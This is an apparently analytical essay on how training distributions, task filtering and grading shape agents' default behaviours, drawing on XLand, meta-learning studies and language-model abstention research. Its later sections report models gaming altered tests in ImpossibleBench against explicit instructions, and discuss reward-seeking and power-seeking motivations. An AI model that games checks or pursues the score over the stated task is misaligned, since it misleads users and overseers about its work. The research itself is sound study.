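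The extra reward helps because the agent starts with no knowledge of the world and has only 10,000 steps to learn. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and updates one entry per step. Given unlimited time, these estimates would converge, and a reward for eating would be enough to teach the agent to open boxes, since it can't eat otherwise. In 10,000 steps, it has to find the boxes, discover that opening one and eating immediately is rewarded, and update its estimates for the earlier steps on the route through repeated trial and error. A reward for opening a box gives it something to learn from sooner. An agent that already knew the map and the rules could plan its meals and wouldn't need the extra reward.

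Even this agent's balance between opening boxes and eating is delicate. With some of the other reward functions, it kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because it did not stop to eat after opening them.

In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the built-in reward captures what all six worlds have in common, and the agent learns the positions of the boxes, which differ between worlds, during its lifetime. A network trained on many goals might similarly learn a fixed preference for steps that most goals share and use the goal input to choose the rest. The analogy is limited because Singh and colleagues searched for good reward functions from outside the agent, whereas ordinary training adjusts a policy and need not produce anything like an internal reward. Their agent also had a single measure of success rather than many goals.

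The analogy also gives a reason to expect defaults to weaken as agents improve. If a default saves an agent the effort of working out what its goal requires, an agent that can work this out easily gains less from the default. Koch and colleagues' remark about larger networks supports the same expectation. But needing a default less would not make an agent lose it if the default does not hurt its performance.

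### Common steps and goals that forbid them

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that useful steps could become goals in much more capable systems. They consider a large model that learns from human feedback on a wide range of computer tasks, and assume that, other things being equal, it is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. A wider range of tasks would remove many misleading correlations between reward and the surroundings, but many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring them. If that goal isn't rewarded on a few tasks, the model could still learn it, along with narrow exceptions for those tasks. They also expect such goals to remain useful after training, for roughly the same reasons as during it. This fits the instrumental convergence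 thesis, which holds that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. They offer their argument as a hypothesis and do not test it, though they draw on earlier experiments, including keys and chests.

Ngo and colleagues also cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states with high power. But each of these policies is optimal for its own reward. Likewise, an ideal goal-conditioned agent would gather resources only for the many goals that need them. The theorem helps explain why some steps are widely useful, but it doesn't show that a network will also take those steps for goals that don't need them.

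Picking things up helps with many of XLand's goals, but not all. Every predicate has a negation, so for each goal of holding the purple sphere there is also a goal of not holding it. Under not hold(me, purple sphere), an agent that carries the sphere for 90 of the 900 steps loses 10% of the available reward, and an agent that never lets go of it earns nothing. If such goals came up at all often in training, they would discourage a habit of hoarding far more than a wasted step or two would discourage fetching a tool.

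This objection works well against an agent that grabs and keeps whatever its goal mentions, but less well against other forms of the habit. The predicate names only one object, so an agent that picks up a yellow cube instead loses nothing.

An agent can also need to pick up an object even when its goal rules out holding it, because the reward depends only on the state of the world at each step. In one of Stooke and colleagues' hand-written tasks, the agent earns reward while a sphere is neither touching the bottom floor nor in anyone's hands. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw it up a slope and tried to block its way down.

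A goal that negates a relation between two objects is even more compatible with gathering. If the purple and yellow spheres start together, not near(purple sphere, yellow sphere) requires the agent to move one of them away. If they start far apart, the goal is already satisfied, and the agent loses nothing by carrying one of them around as long as it keeps them apart.

Training on goals like these could plausibly teach an agent to pick up objects that look relevant unless its goal says not to hold them. This would be a default with exceptions, much as Ngo and colleagues describe. Such an agent would obey every "not holding" goal in XLand, so its score on those goals would not show the default. A better test would count how often it picks things up when its goal is already satisfied. Another would give it a goal that makes handling objects harmful without mentioning holding, such as "leave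 everything where it is". XLand's four relations cannot express that goal.

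## Facts about the training world that never change

An agent can rely on unchanging facts about its training world as well as on useful steps. For example, no XLand training world contained a place that an agent could enter but not leave, so an agent that ignored the risk of getting trapped lost no reward under any goal. Training on more goals in the same kind of world would not have changed this.

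### The training distribution as a prior belief

In Bayesian statistics, a prior gives the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence is observed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) shows that training a network on a distribution of tasks can produce the same behaviour without anyone programming the rule into it.

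They consider a network with a memory. In each round of training, the designers draw a task θ with probability P(θ), generate a sequence of observations from it, and penalise the network for giving a low probability to what comes next. The network doesn't know which task it is in and can only infer this from the observations so far. The predictions with the lowest average penalty are

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past),

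where P(θ | past) is proportional to P(θ) · P(past | θ). This is Bayes' rule with the training frequency P(θ) as the prior.

Suppose 90% of the training tasks use a fair coin and 10% use a coin with two heads. Of 1,000 training sequences, all 100 from two-headed coins begin with three heads, and so do about 112 of the 900 from fair coins. After three heads, the coin is therefore two-headed in about 47% of cases, and a network that matches these frequencies predicts another head with about 74% probability.

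Suppose we now test this network on a coin with two tails. No such coin occurred in training, so every training sequence that contained a tail came from a fair coin. The ideal network therefore predicts heads with 50% probability after the first tail, and still does after a hundred tails in a row. In general, if P(θ) is 0, its product with P(past | θ) is 0 whatever the evidence, so a fact that holds in every training task acts like a belief held with certainty.

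Even very rare exceptions would make a large difference. Ortega and colleagues show that an ideal predictor loses at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits over a whole sequence by not knowing the task from the start, where P(θ) is the probability of task θ in training. If one training coin in a million had two tails, the bound for that coin would be about 20 bits, and about 20 tails in a row would make the two-tailed coin as likely as a fair one. With no such coins in training, the bound is infinite.

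The result describes an ideal limit. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), it requires a sufficiently expressive network and training that fully converges. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested how close real networks come by training them on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines, all simple enough to have a known best solution. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the best solutions, and their internal states carried roughly the same information as the tallies that a Bayesian calculation would keep.

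Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the prior from a trained network. They had the network repeatedly continue sequences of zeros and ones, and calculated the share of ones in each completed sequence. When they started from an empty sequence, these shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the tasks in training. When they started from 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares closely followed the distribution given by Bayes' rule. They warn that different beliefs can lead to the same predictions, so a network that predicts like an ideal Bayesian may have a different prior.

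For a goal-conditioned agent, the goal g is an input and the unknown is the world w. If the designers draw goals and worlds independently, then

P(w | g) = P(w) for every goal g.

The agent should therefore start with the same expectations about the world whatever its goal is and however many goals there are. A world that never occurred in training has a probability of 0 under every goal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that agents of this kind act in new situations as though they knew how uncertain they should be, so unfamiliar surroundings do not make them more careful.

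### A slope outside the usual range

A small regression problem shows how a prior misleads an agent outside training, and which kinds of extra training help. In each task, an unknown slope w relates an input x to a reading y:

y = w · x + noise.

The designers draw w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The network receives one reading, at x = 1, and has to estimate w. If the prior variance is τ² and the noise variance is σ², the best estimate is

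ŵ = y · τ² / (τ² + σ²),

which here is y/2. The prior points to 0, the reading points to y, and both are equally precise, so the best estimate lies halfway between them.

In a test with a slope of 10, the reading averages 10 and the estimate averages 5. Training on a million more slopes from the same distribution wouldn't change this, because the slopes would still average 0 with a variance of 1, and y/2 would still be the best rule for the training tasks.

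Drawing the training slopes from a wider distribution helps, and so does taking more readings in the test. The table gives an ideal network's average estimate when the true slope is 10. In its last row, the training slopes are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1.

| Training slopes | One reading | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Normal, variance 100 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
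| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Under the normal distribution with variance 1, a slope of 10 is extraordinarily unlikely but possible, so enough readings overcome the prior. When training rules out slopes above 1, more readings only move the estimate closer to 1.

The prior does less harm when the readings are free of noise. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes a transformer trained on noise-free linear functions of 20 inputs. Its predictions held up relatively well when the researchers rescaled the slopes. Without noise, 20 suitable examples determine all 20 slopes exactly, so a prior adds nothing after that. The predictions held up less well when the inputs were rescaled, especially to three times or a third of their original size.

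### More tasks and wider tasks

If a network is trained on only a few tasks, its prior could consist of just those tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it stops acting as if no other tasks existed. Each task was a linear function with eight slopes drawn from a normal distribution. The transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples from a task and had to predict each output before seeing it.

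They compared its predictions with those of two ideal rules. The memorising rule treats the training tasks as the only possible ones and averages over them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The general rule allows any slopes from the normal distribution, as y/2 does for one slope.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising rule and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards the general rule. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks moved the transformer towards the memorising rule, but above it, further training moved it towards the general rule, although the memorising rule would have given a lower training loss. Aswadi and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in the network's implicit beliefs, as opposed to its predictions.

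The threshold depends on the setting. Raventós and colleagues found that it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and that it rose roughly in proportion to the number of slopes per task. So we can't infer from these figures how many goals or worlds an agent such as XLand's would need.

The new tasks in these tests came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. Above the threshold, a transformer has learned the distribution instead of the individual tasks, including whatever its tasks have in common. Given one reading from a slope of 10, a network like this would still estimate about 5. Training on more tasks can therefore make a network rely more consistently on a regularity the tasks share.

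Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the training tasks were spread. Each of their tasks had ten slopes, which together form an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on arrows within a set angle of a central direction, with limits from 15° to 180° (every direction), and tested them on arrows at all angles.

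When the limit was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the training range and poorly outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including those left out of training. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°. Goddard and colleagues drew a new arrow for every training sequence and used 128 sequences in each of 58,000 steps. Every transformer therefore trained on about 7.4 million tasks, including those that did poorly outside a narrow training range.

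The required range was very wide. In ten dimensions, a limit of 120° includes about 94% of directions, and 135° includes more than 99%. The share of directions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the change also happened at about 120° in three dimensions, where that limit includes only 75%.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers, each on between 4 and 2,048 fixed tasks, again with different limits on the angle. Transformers trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the training range. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range did well on new tasks inside that range but not outside it. Only transformers trained on many tasks spread over a wide range did well everywhere.

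These results also count against a strict version of the prior-belief account. An ideal Bayesian predictor gives no probability to arrows outside its training range, so its estimate can never leave that range. The transformers beat this predictor on arrows almost opposite to the centre of training, and even those with a limit of 45° had some success outside their range. The transformers with the widest ranges performed much like ordinary least squares, which fits slopes to data without assuming any range. A rule that works for most slopes may be easier for a network to learn than one that also excludes the rest.

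A narrow prior also has advantages. With only a few examples, the transformers trained on narrow ranges predicted more accurately than least squares on tasks in their range. Training therefore rewards a network for relying on what its tasks have in common, particularly when it has little time to gather evidence.

### Assumptions that survive a wide range of tasks

Every task was linear, however widely Goddard and colleagues spread the slopes. Training therefore never required the network to handle any other kind of relationship, just as the varied XLand goals never required the agents to handle traps. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers trained on diverse tasks largely failed when the relationship between inputs and outputs changed in other ways.

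In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer on kinds of mathematical functions it had not been trained on. It often struggled, and behaved as though it were fitting the examples with a kind of function from its training. Similarly, a network limited to straight lines would fit a curve with the closest line.

Varying one aspect of the tasks also does not prepare a model for changes in another. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) tested a simplified transformer trained on a diverse set of tasks, which still worked when the tasks changed but failed when the input distribution did. Goddard and colleagues found that varying the inputs more during training helped with such changes, though the benefit was less clear than that of spreading the slopes.

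This suggests that a vast goal space mainly prepares a goal-conditioned agent for new goals, and does little to prepare it for new physics or new dangers unless some of the goals expose it to them. The comparison is loose, because these transformers predicted numbers and took no actions, so their errors could not keep them from seeing further evidence.

### The chasm in XLand

Stooke and colleagues tested their XLand agents in worlds where the goal was to be near an object on the far side of a chasm. To reach it, an agent had to build a ramp across the chasm from something movable, and if it fell in, it could not get out. The agents fell in and never earned any reward.

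No training world contained an inescapable region, and Stooke and colleagues infer that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. The prior-belief account predicts this, because an agent that could always climb back out during training has no reason to treat a drop as dangerous, whatever its goal.

Training would even have discouraged caution. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by crossing a low area or by taking a detour that takes 10 more steps, and that falling into a trap would lose it 800 steps of reward. The detour is worthwhile only if more than one low area in 80 is a trap. In training none of them were, so an agent that took the detour for safety lost 10 steps each time. Selecting XLand's training tasks by how agents scored on them may have added similar assumptions, such as that the goal is within reach.

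The evidence for the inference is thin, however. Stooke and colleagues describe the chasm tests in a few sentences and don't say how many times they ran them or how often the agents fell in. The agents might also have failed to recognise the chasm, or to work out how to bridge it. They failed in other worlds where they had to build several ramps in a row. An agent that can't build a bridge gets no reward on the near side either, so it loses no reward by falling in. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that ignores traps from one that would avoid them if falling in reduced its reward.

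A more informative test would offer a slow but safe way around the chasm. An agent that treated the chasm as a possible trap would take the detour, and one that assumed it could always climb out would go straight ahead. Repeating the test with different goals would show whether the agent makes this assumption regardless of its goal. The published descriptions of the tests mention only the goal of being near an object, and the tests cannot show whether the agent has something like a belief about traps or a habit of walking towards its target.

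The agents sometimes succeeded even when a fact that had always held in training no longer did. In training, an agent could always reach the upper floors at the start of an episode. Stooke and colleagues describe a test in which a purple pyramid stood on a higher floor with no ramp leading up. The agent first moved around the block, apparently looking for a ramp, and then threw objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

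This could have been partly luck, and Stooke and colleagues consider that the agent may simply throw things when nothing else works. But the agent could experiment because each failed throw left it free to try again. A false assumption does the most damage when acting on it removes the chance to discover the error, as in the chasm, where the first mistake effectively ended the episode.

Some features that stay constant in training cause no trouble when they later change, as when the XLand agents' goal was switched mid-episode. An agent that consults its current goal at every step can handle a change without expecting one. Whether an unchanging fact becomes a weakness therefore depends on whether relying on it changed how the agent acted in training.

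### Knowledge that competence requires

An agent often has to know the facts that are common to all its training worlds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned a world model if it succeeds at a sufficiently wide range of goals. Their world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′.

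Their goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses under different goals can then work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

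The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 20 times in 50 presses or that it opens more than 20 times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows whether it acts as if the door usually opens more than 20 times. Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows down the probability.

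For a transition with probability 0.5, goals of 51 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. Goals about a hundred times as long reduce this bound to about 0.011. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

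The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Most XLand goals take many steps to reach, so this exception mostly does not apply there.

Training on a vast goal space should strengthen an agent's knowledge of how its world behaves, because the physics is the same for every goal. Removing that knowledge would be a mistake. An agent that has learned it can climb out of every pit in its world has learned something true, and this knowledge misleads the agent only if it is moved to a world where some pits are inescapable.

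The theorem has limits that matter for the chasm. It assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out traps, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole situation, whereas XLand agents see only what is in front of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with partial information. Both versions establish only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

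The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for goals of 51 steps and δ = 0.1 is about 0.007, nearly seven times that probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still treat such an event as impossible. An agent with long experience of many goals may therefore not know about a rare danger, even one that occurred in training.

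Richens and colleagues also argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. An agent that knows this can achieve any goal involving the lamp or the fan in the same building without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan or the other way around. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the agent can't know whether the fan will still work.

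## Tasks selected to be solvable and scored

Designers rarely train an agent on every task they could generate. They leave out tasks that would teach it nothing, so the remaining tasks have something in common, however varied the original collection was.

### XLand's three tests

Many of the tasks that XLand's generator produced were too easy or too hard to be useful, so Stooke and colleagues filtered them. For each candidate task, they ran the agent for ten episodes and a control policy, which chose its actions at random, for another ten. An episode's score could range from 0 to 900. A task entered training only if it met three conditions, which Stooke and colleagues illustrate with example thresholds:

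- The agent seldom scores high already. In the example, a single score above 450 in the ten episodes rules the task out.
- The agent usually beats the random policy. In the example, it has to do so by more than 2 points in all ten episodes.
- The random policy does badly. In the example, its average score has to be below 5.

The real thresholds differed between agents and changed during training. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents side by side. When one agent clearly outperformed another on a separate set of tasks, they replaced the weaker agent's thresholds with a slightly altered copy of the stronger agent's.

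The table applies the example thresholds to some invented tasks.

| Task | Agent's scores | Random policy's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No player can reach the object | 0 every time | 0 | Rejected: the agent never beats the random policy |
| The goal is true from the start and nothing disturbs it | 900 every time | 890 | Rejected: both score too high |
| The agent has mastered the task | 600 to 800 | 1 | Rejected: the agent scores too high |
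| The agent succeeds half the time | 0 in five episodes, 200 in five | 1 | Rejected: the agent doesn't beat the random policy often enough |
| The agent succeeds every time, but slowly | 100 to 400 | 1 | Accepted |

A task with no solution can't pass a filter of this kind, whatever the thresholds, because both policies score 0. Under the example thresholds, even tasks that the agent often fails would be rare in training. If the agent earns reward in half of its episodes on a task, the chance of earning it in all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If it earns reward in 90% of them, the chance is about 35%.

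The filter also tends to remove goals that only require the agent to avoid something. A random policy seldom holds any particular object, so it scores nearly 900 under not hold(me, purple sphere), and the filter rejects the task. With a filter this strict, the agent would practise such goals almost only in combination with something it has to bring about, as in near(me, yellow sphere) and not hold(me, purple sphere), even though they seemed the natural way to correct a habit of picking things up. Stooke and colleagues did find that, as training went on, the agent had to change more and more predicates from their starting values before it could earn reward.

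In the first two of the five generations, the agent earned a point each time it made its goal true or made it false again. Changing the situation could therefore earn points under every goal, while leaving it alone never did. Later generations used the ordinary reward, but each learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

Stooke and colleagues had good reasons for both choices. A learning algorithm can't learn from a task on which every action scores 0. New agents they trained without the filter earned reward in markedly fewer tasks, and agents with neither the filter nor the alternating reward failed to learn any meaningful policy.

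### Habits that such a selection should produce

An agent trained on tasks like these should learn to keep trying. Nearly every training task started in a state from which the agent could earn reward, so stopping early would usually have meant missing some of it.

The agent should also learn to act as though every task has a solution. Suppose it solves 95% of solvable tasks within 800 steps, and has just spent 800 steps on a task without solving it. If 20% of its training tasks had no solution, the chance that this task has none is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%. If all of its training tasks had solutions, and we treat the training distribution as the agent's prior belief, the chance is 0, so the agent should conclude only that the solution is hard to find.

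The XLand agent that threw objects around until a slab landed as a ramp fits both expectations. But agents in XLand would probably have learned to persist even if the tasks had not been filtered. They gain nothing by giving up, because stopping scores 0, as failing does, and the episode continues anyway. Adding unsolvable tasks would not have changed that. To learn when to stop, an agent needs both tasks in which trying fails and either a reward for stopping or a penalty for continuing.

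Agents whose tasks require an answer will probably also learn to always return something. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability q of being right then scores q on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining.

Now suppose the problem might have no answer, with probability u, and that "I don't know" earns 1 when that is the case. Let q be the chance of a right answer if one exists. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u) · q, so abstaining is better when

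u > q / (1 + q).

An agent with a 50% chance of solving an answerable problem should abstain once u exceeds one third, while an agent with a 5% chance should abstain once u exceeds about 5%.

The designers can also encourage abstention by changing the grading rule, without adding unanswerable problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount a for "I don't know". An answer with probability q of being correct earns 2q − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when q is below (1 + a) / 2. With a = 0, the agent should abstain when it is less than 50% sure, even if every problem in its training has a solution. When a trained model answers an impossible question, the cause could be that all its training problems were solvable, or that its graders never penalized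 a guess.

### Mathematics problems with missing information

A language model that answers requests is also a goal-conditioned policy, with the request as the goal and the words of the reply as the actions. The model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Many developers then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. These problems vary widely, but nearly all of them are solvable, because a program can check an answer only if there is one.

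Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects a model's tendency to say "I don't know". They trained four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer scored 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scored 0.

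After this training, all four models refused unanswerable problems much less often. On a set of word problems with missing or contradictory information, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. But even before the training, each model refused 20% or less of unanswerable questions, averaged over the three sets. Most of the failure to abstain therefore predates the reinforcement stage and must come from pretraining or earlier tuning.

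Shi and colleagues then replaced some training problems with unanswerable versions. They had another model, o3-mini, delete a key fact from a problem, make it ambiguous or add an impossible condition. On these versions, "I don't know" scored 1 and any other answer scored 0. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The refusal rates come from 246 unanswerable problems that people had checked. The accuracy figures are averages over eight runs on 40 problems from a 2023 American competition.

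| Model | Refusals after ordinary training | Refusals with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |

On the other four sets of answerable problems, accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 percentage points. The drops in the table are larger but may be partly noise. The smallest model lost 10 points of accuracy while learning to refuse almost nothing, so excessive refusing can't explain its drop.

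Shi and colleagues also tried making 1%, 30% and 50% of the problems unanswerable. At 1%, the models refused hardly more often than with none. The smallest model began to refuse reliably only at 30%. A model that answers every problem loses at most 0.01 in average reward when 1% of the problems are unanswerable, and at most 0.1 when 10% are. Agents in the mazes likewise stopped heading for the usual corner only once the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. At 50%, accuracy on ordinary problems fell noticeably for most of the models.

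The two instruction-tuned models (models already trained to follow requests) often reached their final refusal rate within the first 50 training steps, so they could probably already detect missing information and only had to learn to say so.

Models trained with the altered problems also refused more unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. When altered problems made up 10% of the training data, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of these questions, up from 1%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason about what they don't know. However, all their answerable test problems were technical, mostly in mathematics. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would produce the same figures.

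The experiment changes two things: it adds unanswerable problems and rewards declining them. Shi and colleagues mainly blame rewards that fail to discourage overconfident answers. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could add unanswerable problems on which every reply earns 0. If refusals stayed rare, as the calculation above predicts, solvable problems would not be the whole explanation. A second experiment could keep every problem answerable and penalize wrong answers, to test how much grading alone restores refusals.

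*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) took the approach further by also rewarding a model that declines a question for correctly identifying what is missing. A model with 3 billion weights trained this way improved substantially on unanswerable questions, becoming competitive with much larger systems, and still did well on answerable ones. This makes it less likely that a lack of ability explains why small models fail to abstain.

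### Questions outside mathematics

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models abstain when a question is unanswerable. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 such questions. Some leave out a necessary fact, as when a person asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The datasets also include questions that nobody can answer yet, questions with false premises and mathematics problems stripped of their context. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample.

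Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained from unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they had improved most.

This comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement than it may seem, because both models became reasoning models by imitating written-out reasoning from other models, without a reinforcement stage of their own. Their habit of always answering could have come from those examples.

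The clearest evidence about reinforcement comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. They trained it first on example replies, then on comparisons between better and worse replies, and finally by reinforcement on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. On most kinds of questions, the model abstained more reliably after the first two stages but less reliably after reinforcement. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that optimizing for clear-cut rewards affected how the model handles uncertain questions.

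Questions with missing context were an exception, because the model became much worse at abstaining on them in the first stage, when it was only copying examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained few such questions. If so, training on answerable questions can teach a model to answer everything even without a reward, which is evidence that the grading rule is not the only cause.

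Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the thinking limit of one of the reasoning models from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). With more thinking, its accuracy rose, but its abstention did not improve or got worse. There was often doubt in its chain of thought before it gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

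These findings are better explained by a habit of always returning something than by a belief that every problem has a solution. A model with that belief would have no reason to express doubt that a question was answerable. Pretraining probably prevents the belief from forming, since ordinary text contains many questions that nobody could answer. Instructions also weaken the habit somewhat. When Kirichenko and colleagues described to the models the situations in which they should not answer, the models abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstentions.

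### Programming tasks that no honest solution can pass

Developers commonly score a program by running tests on it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests to contradict the written description of the task. In one version they changed the expected result of a single test, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by violating its instructions, and Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks it passed its cheating rate.

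The study tested eight models available in 2025 on 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained programming puzzles. Each had two versions, one with a single altered test and one with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered test. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

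Letting the models submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks from 33% with a single submission to 38%. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a task at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

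The two OpenAI models therefore seem to have had a strong tendency to submit something, but when they could ask for help, they often submitted a request for it instead of a solution. Without that option, a model that recognised the conflict still had turns left and a failing test. Whether a model keeps trying in that position depends partly on the options the designers provide, as it did in XLand.

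On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks when the instructions forbade changing the tests but didn't mention that they might be wrong. When the instructions told the models to stop if they found a faulty test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the software tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Behaviour that changes this much with the wording of the request is not fully goal-invariant, though the wording apparently has less influence in longer and more complicated work.

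Zhong and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiment can't show where the tendency comes from. It could come from reinforcement on tasks whose tests can be passed, or from pretraining, since published code usually passes its tests and programmers often treat a failing test as a fault in the code. The models might also have taken the tests as a better guide to what the user wanted than the description. The explicit instruction to trust the description makes this explanation less likely, at least for the strictest wording.

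### Raising the score as a strategy for every task

Every task in reinforcement training is also scored, so "find out what raises the score, and do that" is a strategy that works for every goal. If an agent could follow it perfectly, by definition no other policy would earn more on any training task.

In XLand, this strategy hardly differs from pursuing the stated goal, because the program calculates the reward directly from the goal. The two diverge when the score is only a proxy for what the designers want, such as when they use a handful of tests to judge whether an agent has written a program that works.

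Suppose that in 3% of programming tasks the tests are faulty and an honest solution fails them. An agent that writes what the tests accept gains up to 0.03 in average reward over an agent that follows the description. It also has to work out how the tests behave, which may be wasted effort in the other 97% of tasks. If that effort reduces average reward by less than 0.03, training favours the shortcut of pursuing the score, whereas it at least slightly discourages a habit of fetching useless tools.

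Varying the tasks more doesn't obviously help. Ruthenis argued that enough variety leaves an agent with only what training rewards, which for a goal-conditioned agent was meant to be "achieve the stated goal". But variety doesn't rule out "raise the score", and an agent that pursues the score gets more reward wherever the two conflict.

Mallen and Shlegeris discuss this kind of argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, such as motivations, that are active in different contexts. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it produces earns reward, so we should expect AIs to have patterns whose behaviour causes training to select them. Training should favour a motivation to obtain reward, because it leads to rewarded behaviour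 in every task where the agent can tell what earns reward.

But other motivations can earn just as much reward. Mallen and Shlegeris note that some people expect powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect reward to "chisel" context-dependent patterns into them, and still others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these motivations can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards highly. An agent that makes tests pass in programming, gives a definite number in mathematics and follows format rules in writing could earn as much in training as one that wants a high score and works out each time how to get it.

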